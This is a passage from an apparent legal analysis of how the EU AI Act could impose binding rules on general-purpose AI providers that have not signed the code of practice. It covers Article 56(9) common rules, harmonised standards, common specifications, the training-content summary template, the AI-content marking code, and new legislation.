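| Common rules under Article 56(9) | The Commission, after a vote by member states | Every provider | Probably not | Closed unless the Commission finds the code inadequate |
| Harmonised standard | Standards bodies write it at the Commission's request | Nobody | Yes | No request for general-purpose AI models as of May 2026 |
| Common specifications under Article 41 | The Commission, after a vote by member states | Nobody directly | Yes, if the result is at least equivalent | Closed until a request for a standard has failed |
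| Template for the training-content summary | The AI Office | Every provider | No | In use since August 2025 |
| Common rules on marking AI-generated content | The Commission, after a vote by member states | Providers and professional users of generative AI systems | Probably not | Closed unless the Commission finds the marking code inadequate |
| New legislation | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Whomever the law names | Depends on the law | The 2026 amendment went in the opposite direction |

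### Common rules under Article 56(9)

The 2026 amendment did not change Article 56(9). As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that paragraph lets the Commission provide common rules by implementing act if a code of practice "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The rules could cover everything a code is supposed to cover. Member states would vote on them under the examination procedure, as they would have voted on general validity.

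The Commission may set common rules for providers of general-purpose AI models if the code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or is found inadequate. It published the code on 10 July 2025 and found it adequate on 1 August, so only a later finding of inadequacy could now trigger this power.

A provider opposed to common rules could argue that lawmakers meant them as an emergency measure for August 2025, when the duties in Articles 53 and 55 began and companies might have had no code to follow. The sentence allowing such rules opens with that date and refers to "its assessment" in the singular, and the AI Office has already made that assessment.

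The provider could also point out that Article 56(6) separates two tasks. The Commission must assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and it must regularly evaluate whether the code achieves its objectives. If an evaluation in 2028 showed that signatories were carrying out their safety tests carelessly, the code would be failing in practice but would still cover the obligation to test. On this argument, the Commission could put pressure on the signatories or have the code revised, but it could not replace the code with common rules.

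The contrary argument is that the date applies only to the condition about finishing a code, because the condition about inadequacy has its own "if" and no date. The Commission also does not seem to have regarded its finding as final, since Digital Policy Alert records that the 2025 opinion left the code subject to further monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation.

A code can also become inadequate even if its text stays the same. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so a code that covered this obligation in 2025 may no longer cover it in 2028 if researchers discover a much better way to test for loss of control that the code doesn't mention. The AI Office's regular reviews may also produce a new version, which the Commission would have to assess and could find inadequate.

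The argument that the power continues is the stronger one. When lawmakers rewrote Article 56(6) in July 2026, the deadline had passed almost a year earlier and the code had already received a favourable assessment. They still kept the duty to evaluate codes regularly, as well as Article 56(9), which could no longer have any effect if only the first assessment counted. The duty to keep evaluating is the better evidence, because the same amendment left so many other matters unresolved that its silence on Article 56(9) means little.

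Even so, the Commission could hardly use the power against a company simply for refusing to sign, because the power depends on the code's content rather than the number of signatures. To bind Meta, the Commission would have to take utmost account of the Board's opinion and then publish a finding that the code it endorsed does not cover Articles 53 and 55. The signatories would lose the document they rely on. If neither the code nor the technology had changed, Meta could ask the EU's courts to annul the rules, arguing that the Commission had misused its powers.

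### Why common rules would bind everyone

Common rules would bind signatories and non-signatories alike, because they would spell out duties that every provider already has. Article 56(9) doesn't mention signing.

The Commission would issue common rules in place of a code that was missing or inadequate, and those rules would be as new to signatories such as Google as to non-signatories such as Meta. Extending a collective agreement, by contrast, creates new obligations only for outsiders, because the agreement already binds the association's members.

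The practical result for Meta could still be similar. If the Commission thought only the Safety and Security chapter had become inadequate, it might still copy measures from the Copyright chapter into the common rules. Meta would then have to follow wording it had refused to sign, at least where that wording only added detail to Article 53, because an implementing act may not create new duties.

It is less clear whether a provider could comply with common rules in some other way. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard show compliance by alternative adequate means. Common rules are neither of these, which gives a company an argument, though a weak one, that it could still use alternative means. Such means only show that a provider has met a duty, and common rules would define the duty itself more closely. If the rules required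 safety tests every six months, a company that tested once a year could not show by other means that it had met the requirement. The Commission could avoid the dispute by writing an exception for equivalent methods into the rules.

*Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* still lists common rules as an optional measure, but the Commission has had no ground to adopt them, because the only code for general-purpose AI models has a favourable assessment. The common rules may have had their main effect earlier, as a threat, because the Commission could have written them without providers if providers had boycotted the drafting of the code.

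### Harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models

A harmonised standard would not be binding, but it could change a non-signatory's position more than anything else on the list. Under Article 40(1), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a general-purpose AI model that conforms to a published harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the Chapter V obligations that the standard covers. If a standard covered only cybersecurity, a provider that followed it would still have to prove that it met its other obligations.

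If Meta followed a standard, the burden of proof would shift to the authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains. Meta would then be in a better position than Google is today, without having signed anything.

However, Meta might not avoid the substance of the code, because the people writing a standard would probably borrow from it. The code is the only detailed text that the Commission has accepted for these duties. Meta's engineers could try to influence the standard, since the committee that drafts European AI standards includes industry experts, who join through their national standards bodies.

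A harmonised standard would also affect signatories, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code only until such a standard is available. It is unclear how much having signed the code would help them after that.

Standards for the obligations in Chapter V are still some way off. Article 40(2), reproduced in *Article 40*, requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk AI systems without undue delay and, "as applicable", standards for the Chapter V obligations. That phrase seems to leave the Commission some choice over when to ask, and it has not acted quickly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test the code in practice first. He warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030, and that technological advances could make the standards less relevant.

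In May 2026 the Commission's FAQ still described the standards in development as covering only high-risk AI systems, in ten areas including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The EU's 2026 amendment then obliged the Commission to request more standards, again only for high-risk systems. The Commission may have requested standards for general-purpose AI models later that year, but that would have been a change of plan.

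Even a standard requested promptly would take years. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in 2023 and expected the standards bodies to publish the first of them in 2026. The Commission would then still have to review them before publishing their references in the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard requested in early 2027 would be usable in about 2030, which fits Bertuzzi's estimate.

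The Commission has good reason to wait, because methods for testing AI models are changing quickly and standards are slow to revise. Waiting mainly disadvantages companies that have not signed the code, because they have no recognised way to demonstrate compliance in the meantime.

### Common specifications if standardisation fails

The Commission has a fallback if the standards bodies let it down. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, it may write common specifications for general-purpose AI models by implementing act. It must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of these things must have gone wrong:

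- No standards body accepted the request.
- The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standards did not deal sufficiently with concerns about fundamental rights.
- The standards did not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable standard and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period. The Commission has to consult an advisory forum, and the member states vote on the draft. If a suitable standard appears later, the Commission must repeal the specifications that the standard covers.

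Under Article 41, a model that conforms to common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that conforms to a harmonised standard. The Commission's FAQ calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which correctly distinguishes standards from codes but omits common specifications.

A provider may still use its own method, but it must justify that the method complies with the Act "to a level at least equivalent" to the common specifications. This seems stricter than the rule for companies that decline the code. Under that rule, the imaginary developer with the in-house testing team has to show that its tests are adequate. If common specifications called for outside evaluators, it would apparently have to show that its tests were at least as good as theirs.

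That makes common specifications the closest thing left in the Act to a code that sets a benchmark for everyone, although a company could still comply by a different method. The Commission cannot adopt them yet, because a request for a standard must first fail, and it has put off standardisation without making one.

### The template for the training-content summary

The AI Office's template for the summary of training content required by Article 53 already binds every provider. *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025), a client note from the law firm Skadden, lists the template, dated 24 July 2025, as a form that providers must use.

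The AI Office could issue the template for the public summary of training content without a vote by the member states. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek must fill it in for any new model they place on the EU market, just as Google must. Open-source models are not exempt, and signing the code does not fulfil this duty, since none of the code's three chapters deals with it.

Using the AI Office's template is part of the duty, so a provider cannot write the summary in its own format and call that an alternative means of compliance. If a provider thinks the template requires too much, its best argument is that Article 53 requires only a sufficiently detailed summary, and that the AI Office may not use the template to ask for more.

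The template also provides some evidence about what "general validity" means. When lawmakers wanted every provider to use the same document, they wrote that document into the duty itself. They could have required providers to test their models "in accordance with the code of practice", but Article 55 contains no such requirement. It is therefore less likely that they meant the undefined phrase "general validity" in Article 56 to have the same effect.

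The Commission can also amend the lists of required documentation in Annexes XI and XII by delegated act to keep up with technological developments. These changes apply to providers whether or not they signed the code. The Commission cannot use this power to require a particular way of testing for systemic risk.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the Act covers AI systems and the content they produce. Providers of generative AI systems must mark their output so that machines can detect it as artificial. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems professionally, must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

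The code of practice for these duties came out on 10 June 2026. The Commission found it adequate on 8 July and the AI Board did so the next day, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão. Both acted before the 2026 amendment took effect. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that under the new procedure, a single Commission opinion, issued after consulting the Board, will have the same legal effects.

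By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The signatories include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, and are a much more varied group than the developers that signed the general-purpose AI code. Meta signed the section for providers. xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

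Companies that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission warns that different market surveillance authorities will assess those measures individually, so a company that sells an image generator in ten countries might have to persuade several of them. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, as xAI does with Grok, the AI Office would generally assess the measures instead.

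In practice the marking code may leave non-signatories less room to comply by other means than the general-purpose AI code does. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the Commission and the Board concluded that no single technique can yet make marking effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as Article 50 requires. The code therefore generally calls for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A company that uses only a watermark may try to prove that this is enough, but it would be arguing against the conclusion of both bodies.

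According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code distinguishes measures that the law requires from voluntary ones. A non-signatory that omits a legally required measure will find it hard to argue that the measure was optional. Signing doesn't guarantee protection either, because the authorities can still investigate whether a signatory marks its content properly.

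If the Commission finds a marking code inadequate, the amended Article 50(7) allows it to adopt common rules after a vote by member states. The paragraph sets no deadline, so companies could not argue that the power expired in 2025. The Commission cannot use the power at present because the assessments of the code are favourable. A later assessment could conceivably differ, since Faegre Drinker notes that robust ways of marking AI-generated text remain limited. The AI Office is to review this code, too, at least every two years.

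Common rules of this kind would apply to every provider and deployer with duties under Article 50(2) or (4), whether or not they had signed. They could not require Meta to follow the general-purpose AI code, because they could cover only the marking and labelling of content.

### New legislation

To make the code itself binding on Meta, the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again. They could write selected measures, such as outside evaluation before release, into Article 55, or add a sentence requiring every provider to follow the code.

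A single sentence requiring providers to follow the code would be easier to draft than writing selected measures into Article 55, but it would cause more problems once in force. If it referred to the code as updated from time to time, the experts who write the next version would in effect be making law. If it referred only to the version of July 2025, providers would have to keep using its methods after better ones had appeared. Writing selected measures into Article 55 would take longer, but lawmakers would have to justify each one, and companies would know exactly what the law required.

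The Parliament and the Council may add duties to the Act, so either approach would avoid the strongest objection to a binding form of general validity, which is that the Commission may not add them by implementing act. Meta could still invoke its freedom to conduct a business under the EU Charter, but it would have to show that the new duties were disproportionate.

New legislation would probably be slow. The original Act took more than three years, and the 2026 amendment took almost eight months from proposal to signature, even with an urgent deadline and hardly any disagreement about codes.

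Lawmakers would also have to explain a change of direction, because in July 2026 they abolished even the optional power to approve the code. They might decide that binding measures had become necessary after a serious incident involving a non-signatory's model, or if there were evidence that the AI Office could not judge non-signatories' own methods within a reasonable time.
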